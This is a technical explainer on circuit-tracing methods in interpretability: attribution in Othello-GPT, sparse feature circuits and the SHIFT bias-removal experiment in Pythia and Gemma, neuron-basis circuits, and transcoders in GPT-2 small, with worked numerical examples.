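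They add that patching can't identify both inputs of an OR gate either. This is true when patching removes one input at a time, because the other input keeps the output at 1. But *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes this from the reverse procedure, which starts from a corrupted run and restores one activation at a time. If both inputs are 0 in the corrupted run, this procedure identifies both, because restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1.

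To check the ADC approximation against direct patching, He and colleagues took the three most active features in each MLP layer on ten games, 180 in all. For each feature, they listed the five largest contributors according to each method. The average overlap, measured as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists, was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four items score 0.67, so the methods usually agreed on about four out of five. But direct patching re-runs only the module in question, so this comparison doesn't test how a feature affects the model's moves.

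### Features and circuits

To label a feature, He and colleagues collected the 2,048 board states, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most. They then counted how often each last move, disc position and legal move occurred in those states. For one feature in layer 0, the last move was f-1 in all 2,048. These labels describe a feature's strongest activations and may not hold for weaker ones.

The features they describe roughly follow the order in which a programmer might solve the task:

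- Many features in layer 0 mark the current move, sometimes along with the direction in which it flips a disc.
- From the attention output of layer 1 to the MLP output of layer 4, many describe the board, such as "e-2 is mine".
- The attention output of layer 5 has many features for empty squares.
- The last MLP has many for legal moves, and these raise the logit of the matching move directly.

Their main example comes from the eighth move of a randomly chosen game. White has just played b-4 and captured the black disc on c-3, because it already held d-2 on the same diagonal. A feature in the layer-1 MLP, L1M379, indicates that c-3 and d-4 now belong to the player who has just moved. According to ADC, its three largest contributors are features of the layer-0 attention output, which retrieve the three discs on the diagonal, played at moves 6, 7 and 8. The attention heads also supply the discs'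 colours, and He and colleagues conclude that the MLP acts as an "and" gate for the pattern white, black, white.

The circuit is plausible, but the three contributions alone don't show that the inputs are combined with an "and". When all three inputs are 1, $\text{ReLU}(a+b+c-2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(a+b+c)$ both give each input an ADC of 1, even though the first neuron needs all three inputs to fire and the second needs only one.

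L1M379 then feeds a feature in the attention output of layer 2, L2A474, which represents the ownership of six squares. Its three largest contributors come from three different moves:

| Source | What the feature represents | Main head in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move 6 (White), L1M179 | d-2 is mine | Head 5 |
| Move 7 (Black), L1M755 | three squares from c-2 to e-4 are mine | Head 2 |
| Move 8 (White), L1M379 | c-3 and d-4 are mine | Head 5 |

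"Mine" at move 7 means Black's, so those three squares must count as the opponent's at move 8. The attention patterns suggest that head 5 attends to the player's own moves and head 2 to the opponent's. That would let head 5 copy ownership unchanged while head 2 reverses it. For each source, the main head accounts for 105% to 113% of the total contribution, and the other heads contribute close to nothing.

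However, these three features supply only a small part of L2A474's activity. He et al. report that most of the other contributors have the same or similar meanings, so a complete graph would contain many near-duplicates. Even in this small model, about 1,000 features are active at each position.

### Comparison with probes

Researchers had already studied Othello-GPT with probes, which are classifiers that predict a chosen property, such as the state of a square, from the model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, while small nonlinear networks got the error down to 1.7%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to mine, yours and empty, and linear probes then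 reached 99.6% accuracy.

The dictionaries, which were trained without labels, support this second description. He et al. say they found every type of feature that probes had found. They don't report how many squares had a feature, however, so some may have had none.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured this for SAEs on the residual stream of the original Othello-GPT. For each square and colour, they took the single feature that best predicted it and calculated its F1 score, which combines how often the feature's predictions are correct with the share of cases it detects. The average was 0.52 for their best SAE, compared with 0.99 for linear probes. When they pooled all features that were at least 95% precise for some square, they could reconstruct boards with a score of 0.95. Most of the information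 was present, but often in features that don't correspond to one square each. L2A474, with its six squares, is an example from the smaller model.

The probing work also had stronger causal evidence. Nanda et al. added a probe's direction to the residual stream to change the colour of one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. He et al. explain more of how the model computes the board, but they report no comparable test of their circuits.

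### How far the circuits generalise

He et al. say they present representative cases with clean structures and don't claim a universal understanding of the model. Both circuits above come from one early position, at move 8. Nanda et al. found that from about move 30 the original model often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that simpler circuits, which don't need the whole board, also operate late in the game, and a trace from move 8 can't show those circuits.

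Both circuits also lie in the first three layers, which may be the easiest to interpret. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input, on a model that plays 6×6 Othello. Simple rules about the game almost perfectly predicted 58.1% of the features in the first layer but only 1.8% in the sixth and last. Zhang concludes that complete circuit tracing on that model remains an open challenge. Circuit tracing is harder still in language models, where there is no board to check the features against.

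Like attribution-patching scores, ADC values apply only to the input they were computed on. Suppose feature A in the two-neuron example is half as active and B stays the same. Neuron 1 now receives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and neuron 2 receives −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, so both gates are open. A's contribution is still 3, but B's goes from −1 to −3, even though only A's activity changed.

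## Sparse feature circuits in Pythia-70M

In March 2024, a month after the Othello work, Marks and colleagues used gradient estimates to trace circuits of SAE features in a language model. Unlike He and colleagues, they also tested the circuits by ablating the rest of the model. Most of the experiments use Pythia-70M. A revised version of the paper, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, adds experiments on the much larger Gemma-2-2B.

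### Features and errors as nodes

Cunningham and colleagues had shown how much dropping an SAE's reconstruction error harms a model, so Marks and colleagues keep the error in. Wherever they have a dictionary, they split the activation $x$ into features and error, then overwrite it with their sum:

$$x \leftarrow b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

The two sides are equal, so the model's output stays the same, but researchers can now patch or differentiate each $f_i$ and $\varepsilon$ like any other variable in the computation. The nodes of a sparse feature circuit are these features and errors, with one set for each token position. A feature node is a single number, while an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers.

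Marks et al. trained 19 dictionaries of 32,768 features each, one for the token embeddings and three for each of the six layers (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). They report that the dictionaries left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, though their table lists 17% for one attention layer. These percentages understate how much the errors affect the model. Replacing the layer-2 residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.55, which multiplies its perplexity by about 1.7.

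### Scoring nodes and edges

The algorithm takes a set of prompt pairs, a metric $m$ and two thresholds. It first estimates the indirect effect of every node. With the simplest gradient estimate, the chain rule gives

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(f_i) = (\nabla_x m \cdot v_i)\,\big(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\big), \qquad \widehat{\text{IE}}(\varepsilon) = \nabla_x m \cdot \big(\varepsilon^{\text{patch}} - \varepsilon^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

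A feature scores highly if its activity differs between the two prompts and the metric is sensitive to its direction. The scores at one location add up to the attribution-patching estimate for the whole activation, so this step leaves nothing out either.

Take again the made-up activation $(2.7,\ 0.8,\ 0.2)$, with $f_1 = 2$, $f_2 = 1$ and an error of $(0.1,\ 0,\ 0.2)$. Suppose that on the second prompt $f_1$ stays at 2, $f_2$ rises to 3 and the error becomes $(0,\ 0.1,\ 0.5)$, and that the gradient of the metric is $(0.5,\ 1,\ 2)$.

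| Node | Change | Gradient along it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Error | (−0.1, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.5, 1, 2) | 0.65 |
| Whole activation | (1.1, 1.7, 0.3) | (0.5, 1, 2) | 2.85 |

The error accounts for under 3% of the squared change in the activation but 23% of the effect, because the metric is sensitive to changes in the error's direction.

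"Sparse Feature Circuits" uses ten-step integrated gradients in its experiments because a single gradient underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. It then averages each node's score over the examples and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds the node threshold in absolute value.

If the error is calculated as $x - \hat{x}$, standard software gives every feature a gradient of zero, because raising a feature lowers the error by the same amount and leaves the activation unchanged. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant when computing gradients. This alone would distort the gradients that reach earlier layers, so they also pass the gradient for $x$ directly back, bypassing the dictionary.

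Next come the edges. Let $u$ be an earlier node and $d$ a later one. When one of them is in the residual stream and the other is in an adjacent attention or MLP output, the edge's score is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\, \nabla_u d \;\, (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

Reading from the right, the factors are the change in $u$ between the prompts, the response of $d$ to $u$, and the response of the metric to $d$. (Pythia's attention and MLP blocks both read the residual stream as it enters the layer, so no edge runs from one to the other within a layer.)

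An edge from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the next needs a correction. The derivative $\nabla_u d$ includes everything $u$ does to $d$, and some of that passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, which have edges of their own. Marks and colleagues subtract those routes, writing $c$ for each intermediate node:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \,\Big(\nabla_u d - \sum_{c} \nabla_c d\; \nabla_u c\Big)(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

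Suppose $u$ rises by 2, $d$ rises by 0.9 for each unit of $u$, and the metric rises by 1.5 for each unit of $d$. The uncorrected score is 1.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 2.7. Now suppose an MLP feature between them rises by 0.5 for each unit of $u$ and raises $d$ by 0.8 for each unit it rises. That path accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the 0.9, which leaves 0.5 for the direct edge. The corrected score is 1.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, and the remaining 1.2 comes from the path through the MLP feature.

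When $d$ is an error node, calculating $\nabla_u d$ in full would take 512 backward passes, one for each entry of $d$. "Sparse Feature Circuits" avoids this by first computing $\nabla_d m$, holding it constant, and then differentiating the single number $\nabla_d m \cdot d$, which takes one pass.

An edge's score thus estimates the upstream node's effect on the metric through $d$. A feature can strongly affect $d$ and still have a weak edge to it if $d$ has little influence on the answer. The method removes edges that score below the second threshold.

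The method combines scores differently depending on the data. If all the sentences follow a template, so that the subject is always the second word, the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes, and each node's score is a mean over examples. For free text, the method first sums the scores over positions within each example, then averages over examples, so a feature appears only once and the graph doesn't show where it acted. In both cases, a feature that helps on half of the examples and hurts equally on the rest gets an average score of zero.

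### Tests on subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on the agreement of verbs with their subjects. Each pair of prompts differs only in whether the relevant noun is singular or plural:

| Sentence type | Example | Verbs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
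| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

The last two are harder because another noun stands between the subject and its verb.

Sparse Feature Circuits scores a circuit on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains after setting every node outside the circuit to its average value at that position in the dataset. Completeness is the share that remains after ablating the circuit instead and keeping everything else. Its ideal value is 0, and a high score would mean that the model can do the task using nodes outside the circuit.

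In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes were enough to account for most of the model's preference, averaged over the four sentence types and measured on held-out pairs, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few nodes of the feature circuit removed the behaviour even with every error node left in place. Removing it by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

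These comparisons favor the features, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because one error node holds as many numbers as 512 neurons. They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs reduced the circuit's performance moderately, but removing those of the residual stream reduced it severely, and adding more features did not restore full performance. This makes sense because an attention or MLP output is only one addition to the residual stream, while later layers receive all their input through it.

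The scoring also starts at layer 2, leaving the first two layers intact. This is reasonable because components in those layers mostly respond to particular words, and the held-out sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit. But as a result, the faithfulness scores test how later layers use the subject's number and give little evidence about how early layers extract it from the noun.

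People also found the features easier to understand than neurons. Raters scored interpretability from 0 to 100, giving random neurons an average of 32.6 and random features 52.8. The 30 features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, compared with 30.2 for the corresponding neurons. The raters came from an online community of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so the absolute scores may differ for other readers. They also tended to label features by topic and overlook grammar, which matters because the task is entirely about grammar.

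### The relative-clause circuit

For a closer look, Marks and colleagues raised the node threshold until the circuit for agreement across a relative clause was small enough to annotate by hand. It has 86 nodes. On a prompt such as "The girl that the teacher sees", the graph runs roughly as follows:

1. At "girl", features in the embeddings and early layers detect a singular noun.
2. At "that", other features detect the start of a clause or phrase that modifies the noun.
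3. At "sees", the last word of the clause, attention layers bring in the subject's number from the earlier position.
4. Features in the last layers promote "has" over "have".

A parallel path skips the clause detectors. Its features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms in general. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its features with this one, so the model seems to process "that the teacher sees" and "near the cars" similarly. Gemma's circuit is similar but has an extra kind of feature, which activates at a noun and stays active until the end of its noun phrase, tracking whether the noun was singular.

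The 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21. If the full model preferred the right verb by 4 units and the fully ablated model had no preference, the circuit alone would prefer it by 0.84. Almost four fifths of the behaviour depends on nodes that are not in the diagram. The score does not show whether these are weaker near-duplicates of the nodes in the diagram, in which case the four steps would still be a fair outline, or part of a different mechanism. Gemma's annotated circuit has the same faithfulness but 223 nodes, so an equally partial account of the larger model requires reading more than twice as many nodes.

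Faithfulness also tests only the nodes. Marks and colleagues ablate the nodes outside the circuit, but they don't cut the edges between its nodes that the circuit leaves out. The evidence that these features matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for the edges between them.

### Removing a bias with SHIFT

The most practical experiment in the paper removes an unwanted cue from a classifier. A classifier that diagnoses patients from X-rays, for instance, could learn an irrelevant difference between a hospital's images of sick and healthy patients. If that difference predicts the diagnosis perfectly in the training data, no one can detect the mistake from that data alone. SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) relies on a person to spot such a cue among the features.

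Marks and colleagues simulated the problem with *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia's activations to separate professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. They then traced the classifier's circuit, estimating the effect of setting each feature to zero because they had no prompt pairs. The circuit contained 67 features, and after looking at texts that activated each one, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. Many simply responded to gendered pronouns or names. They ablated those 55 and, in a further step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data. In Gemma, they ablated 43 of the circuit's 46 features.

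The results below come from a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A gender accuracy of 50% means that the output carries no information about gender. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy for profession.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
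|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
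| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

SHIFT raised Pythia's worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%, and retraining raised it to 89.0%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on unbiased labels. Retraining did not bring the bias back, presumably because the activations no longer contained much information about gender. The random ablations had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. Ablating neurons worked badly even when the researchers chose them using the balanced labels, because the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped to predict profession.

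A concept bottleneck is a stronger baseline. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords that a person chose, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those similarities. On Gemma it reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group without any dictionaries, well above SHIFT before retraining and not far below it afterwards. SHIFT's advantage is that nobody has to list the relevant concepts in advance, but somebody still has to recognise the irrelevant ones. Gender is an easy case because its features respond to "she" or to women's names.

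In SHIFT, a person judges a list of the circuit's features without using the edges between them. The experiment therefore supports the dictionaries and the node scores but does not test the edges.

### Behaviours found by clustering

The researchers chose the agreement and profession behaviours themselves. To find others automatically, they collected passages from The Pile, a large text corpus, in which Pythia-70M predicted the next token correctly and with high confidence. They left out cases where the same pair of tokens had already appeared in the passage, since these would dominate. They clustered the remaining cases by the model's internal state, following a method of Eric Michaud and others, and tried several versions of that state, such as feature activities and gradients. They then ran the circuit algorithm on each cluster, again with zero ablation, and produced thousands of circuits.

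Some clusters combine more than one mechanism. In one, the model continues numbered sequences, as in "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". Some attention features respond to a specific repeated pattern, such as a word that earlier came before "3", while others promote the successor of many different numbers and letters. Together they lead the model to predict "4". In another cluster, the model predicts "to" before an infinitive. One set of features responds to words that can take an infinitive directly, as in "They were excited to", and a second set responds to an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to".

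Marks and colleagues say that evaluating these clusters and circuits is an open problem. They annotated only a few of the circuits, and the examples show that the process can find sensible results but not how often it does.

### Weaknesses of the graphs

As with any attribution score, a feature with the same activity on both prompts gets a score of zero, so it can't appear in the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features in 26 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had a nonzero score on each example.

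This makes the relative-clause circuit harder to interpret. A feature that only detected the start of a clause would respond equally to "The girl that" and "The girls that", so it could not have entered the graph. The clause detectors in the circuit must therefore respond at least somewhat differently to the singular and plural versions. They may encode the subject's number as well as mark the clause, which a label such as "relative clause detector" doesn't convey.

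Error nodes make the decomposition exact, but they can't be interpreted. The graph may show that an error node in layer 3 has a large effect and where it acts, but not what information it contains. Marks and colleagues could label such nodes only by their position among the surrounding features. They noticed that errors accounted for a smaller share of the effect when the dictionaries were better, and suggested using that share to measure dictionary quality. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* instead fixes the errors at their values on the clean prompt. This also preserves the model's output on that prompt, but the circuit then omits any part of the mechanism that lies in the errors.

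Like other gradient scores, the edge scores hold only for the inputs used. They also combine two functions of an attention head, because the gradient passes through both the attention pattern and the copied content. An edge from "girl" to "sees" therefore doesn't show whether the earlier feature supplied the information or helped the head attend to it.

### Larger models and in-context learning

A harder task required changes to the method. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma-1 2B picks up a task from examples in its prompt, as when it completes "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" with "slow". Gemma-1 2B has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M.

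Earlier researchers had found that averaging the residual stream at the arrows over many such prompts gives a "task vector", which makes the model perform the task when added to a prompt without examples. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to split task vectors into SAE features, but they got more than ten features per vector, most of them irrelevant, partly because an average over many prompts is unlike the activations the SAEs were trained on. They therefore started from the SAE's decomposition and optimised the feature weights directly so that the rebuilt vector still made the model perform the task, with an L1 penalty to remove features that didn't help. Across several models, this cut the number of active features by 50% to 80% while preserving the task vector's effect.

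Some of the surviving features are active just before the model carries out a particular task. The antonym feature, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". On the example prompts, about 90% of these features' total activity was on the arrows.

The original circuit algorithm did not work on these prompts without modification. Kharlapenko and colleagues changed it in three ways:

- They grouped token positions by role, such as input, arrow or output, and gave each feature one node per role.
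- They measured the loss on every example pair after the first. With only the last pair, features that performed the task often scored as harmful on the other pairs, perhaps because circuits that copy repeated text dominated the final prediction.
- They used transcoders for the MLP layers in place of SAEs.

The modified method found a second family of features, which detect the task from the completed examples. They activate earlier in the prompt than the features that execute the task, and influence those features through attention and MLP layers. When the researchers disabled the detecting features, the executing features switched off too. This experiment directly tested a connection between features, which the agreement experiments did not do.

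### Sparse circuits from neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute a main argument for dictionaries in this line of work, that circuits made of neurons are far too large. Using the same agreement benchmark, they report nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons on Llama 3.1 8B, and conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

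The main difference is what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted any single entry of an activation vector, and for MLP layers they used the entries of the final output, after multiplication by the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Arora, Wu and colleagues used the entries of the hidden layer, before that multiplication. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden entry separately, which is a reason to expect individual entries to develop their own roles during training. The output's entries are only coordinates, and there is no similar reason to expect each one to be meaningful. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

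With integrated gradients, hidden neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Switching to relevance patching closed the gap. In Llama's MLPs, the hidden activity is a product of two functions of the input, a gate and a value, and relevance patching needs an extra rule to avoid counting it twice. For example, if a neuron's activity is $0.5 \times g \times u$, with the 0.5 frozen, $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, then its activity is 3. The gradient with respect to $g$ is 1, which gives $g$ a contribution of 3. The gradient with respect to $u$ is 1.5, which also gives $u$ a contribution of 3. The contributions sum to 6, twice the neuron's actual activity, so the rule halves each of them.

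Results on Gemma-2 2B and 9B were consistent with those on Llama, but all these models are larger and newer than Pythia-70M, and Arora, Wu and colleagues suspect that the gated design of newer MLPs encourages sparsity. They also evaluated each kind of unit separately. A circuit of 200 MLP neurons leaves the attention layers intact, so its size isn't directly comparable with the 100 nodes of a Pythia circuit, which covers attention, MLP and residual-stream nodes.

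The result seriously weakens the claim that a small circuit requires a dictionary. The original comparison of 100 nodes with 1,500 neurons used a poor choice of neuron. Hidden neurons also need no training and leave no reconstruction error, so their circuits have no opaque error nodes.

It is less clear whether people can understand those circuits. Some of the neurons look as clean as good features, including one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another has positive activity at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative activity on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. Arora, Wu and colleagues found 257 neurons in a circuit for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activity of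 five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. This is good evidence about the 23, but it doesn't explain what the other 234 do. The researchers say that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

SHIFT would be a useful test here because it depends on whether a person can tell what each unit does and remove it without damaging anything else. SHIFT failed with neurons in the original paper, but those neurons were poorly chosen, and the 2026 experiments do not repeat the test with hidden neurons.

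Arora, Wu and colleagues tested edges, which the Pythia experiments had not examined. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, removed the weakest edges between them, and measured how much of the behaviour remained. Faithfulness passed 80% only with about 100,000 edges. A circuit with few nodes may therefore still have too many edges for anyone to follow.

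## Transcoder circuits in GPT-2 small

The edges in the Pythia circuits are products of gradients, and a gradient describes a model only near the prompt it came from. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (June 2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda separated the effects that depend on the prompt from those fixed by the weights. For each MLP in GPT-2 small, they trained a transcoder, a wide, sparse network that predicts the MLP's output from its input. They could then read the connections between features from the transcoders' weights.

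### Linearising an MLP

They had first tried to do this with gradients. In a two-week project the previous winter, Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues (2024), in *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features by Using MLP Linearization*, started with SAE features trained on MLP activations in small models of one and two layers. They wanted to know what in the MLP's input turns a feature on. If the feature reads the MLP's output with encoder vector $w_j$, its activity depends on $w_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x)$. They replaced this nonlinear function with its slope at one input $x_0$:

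$$n_j = \nabla_x \big( w_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x) \big) \Big|_{x = x_0}$$

The vector $n_j$ is a direction in the residual stream, so its dot product with any vector written to the stream estimates how much that vector contributes to the feature. Taking the dot product with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary gives a ranking, called a de-embedding, of how strongly each token would directly activate the feature.

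De-embeddings can reveal inputs that activate a feature but don't appear among its strongest examples. One feature seemed to fire on an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark, as in a list of strings in Python code. Its de-embedding also gave a high score to ह, a Hindi character. When the researchers ran the model on text containing that character, the feature activated, though less strongly.

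However, the direction $n_j$ changes with $x_0$. For a feature in the two-layer model that marks the start of a value in a Python dictionary, Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues computed the slope on 48 examples. The 24 examples with the highest activity gave similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.70 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Their average similarity to the directions from the 24 examples with the lowest activity was only 0.11. Averaging slopes over many strong examples therefore describes a feature fairly consistently when it is already on, but reveals little about what would turn it on elsewhere.

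The slope can mislead even on an example where a feature is strongly active. In the one-layer model, one feature fires on the "'t" in words such as "doesn't". On one example, the linear estimate of attention's contribution was only 0.34, but replacing the attention output with its value on a prompt where the feature was off changed the feature's activity by 1.12. The researchers suspect that the replacement also had nonlinear effects in the MLP, which the estimate ignores.

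Dunefsky and colleagues use an example about Polish surnames to explain why such estimates can't describe an MLP's general behaviour. Suppose an MLP has an input feature for Polish surnames with activity $p$ and another for sports reports with activity $s$, and it computes $\text{ReLU}(p + s - 1.5)$ (an invented formula). In a football report that mentions a Polish surname, both activities are 1, so the ReLU's input is 0.5 and the slope with respect to $p$ is 1. In a recipe by a cook with a Polish surname, $s$ is 0, so the input is −0.5 and the slope is 0. The surname seems decisive in the first text and irrelevant in the second, but you can't read from either slope the general rule that the surname matters only if the text is also about sport.

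When the researchers expressed the dictionary feature in terms of the previous MLP's 16,384 SAE features, 512 scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would put about 370 that high, so no small group stood out clearly. The researchers could not tell whether the model's own connections were this dense or the SAEs had split its activations badly.

### From predicting activations to transcoders

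The alternative is to train a network that imitates the MLP and is easier to interpret. Max Li (not the Li of the Othello work) and others had described such networks in 2023, calling them "MLP stretchers". In January 2024, Adly Templeton and others discussed the idea in "Predicting Future Activations", a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They proposed training a sparse network to predict the activations at a later point in the model, rather than to rebuild its own input as an SAE does.

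Templeton and colleagues had tried this in three places. One version predicted an MLP's neurons after the nonlinearity from their values before it, one predicted the MLP's output from the residual stream before the layer, and one did the same for an attention layer. The first two produced interpretable features, but they could not say whether these were better than SAE features. They expected circuit analysis to be easier because the sparse network's input weights can be compared directly with what earlier layers write to the residual stream, and its output weights with what later layers read from it.

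Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the second version, in which the network spans the whole MLP. They presented it in April 2024 in a forum post, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, and then in the June paper. Xuyang Ge and others used transcoders to study circuits in GPT-2 small at about the same time.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE:

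$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP and $z(x)$ holds the activities of the features. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The second term is the same L1 penalty as in an SAE, but the first term is different. An SAE on the MLP's output would be trained to reconstruct its own input, whereas a transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output given only the MLP's input, $x$. It has to determine which features should be active from $x$ alone, so it must learn what the MLP does with its input.

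Each feature therefore has two vectors, one on each side of the MLP. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines what activates it, and its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, determines what it adds to the residual stream. With an SAE on the MLP's output, a researcher can trace a later feature back to that output but must then account for the MLP's nonlinearity to trace further. With a transcoder, the researcher can go from a feature's decoder vector to its encoder vector and continue tracing backward.

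### Connection strengths that do not depend on the prompt

Let feature $i$ belong to an early layer $\ell$ and feature $j$ to a later layer $\ell'$. Before the ReLU, feature $j$ has the value $e_j \cdot x^{\ell'} + b_j$, where $e_j$ is its encoder vector, $b_j$ is its bias and $x^{\ell'}$ is the input to its MLP. With normalisation set aside, $x^{\ell'}$ is a sum that includes the output of MLP $\ell$, which the transcoder splits further:

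$$\text{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the transcoder's error. Taking the dot product of every term with $e_j$ gives the contribution of each. For feature $i$, it is

$$\text{contribution}(i \to j) = \underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

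Suppose feature $j$ has $e_j = (2,\ 1,\ -1)$ and a bias of −1, and three earlier features have the decoder vectors $d_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, $d_2 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (0.8,\ 0,\ -0.6)$. The first connection strength is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. The table gives the contributions on two invented prompts:

| Earlier feature | Connection strength | Activity, prompt A | Contribution, prompt A | Activity, prompt B | Contribution, prompt B |
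|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4.4 |

If nothing else contributes, feature $j$ has an activity of 5.8 − 1 = 4.8 on prompt A and 5.4 − 1 = 4.4 on prompt B. Different features produce this activity on the two prompts, but the second column stays the same.

A strong connection has no effect while the earlier feature is off, so the fixed connection strengths can't replace an analysis of particular prompts. In their forum post, Dunefsky and colleagues examine a layer-6 feature of GPT-2 small. Features 16382 and 5468 of the layer-0 transcoder had unusually strong connections to it, but on the example prompt the largest contributions came from three other layer-0 features. Many features were connected to the layer-6 feature, but few were active at once, so the contributions on that prompt were much sparser than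 the connection strengths. A brief experiment suggested that the strengths are still a decent guide to which features contribute most over many inputs.

The strengths are not completely fixed, because layer normalisation multiplies all the contributions to a feature at one token position by a factor that varies with the prompt, although this does not change their ranking. The strengths also come from the transcoders' weights, so if a transcoder imitates its MLP by a different mechanism, they precisely describe the transcoder's mechanism, not the model's.

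### Tracing through attention heads

The formula above covers only features at the same token position. To trace an influence from an earlier token, Dunefsky and colleagues go through the OV circuit of an attention head. If the head attends from position $t$ to position $s$ with weight $A_{ts}$, it adds $A_{ts} W_O W_V x_s$ to the stream at $t$. The contribution of an earlier feature $i$ at $s$ to feature $j$ at $t$ is then

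$$A_{ts}\; z_i \,\big( e_j^{T} W_O W_V\, d_i \big)$$

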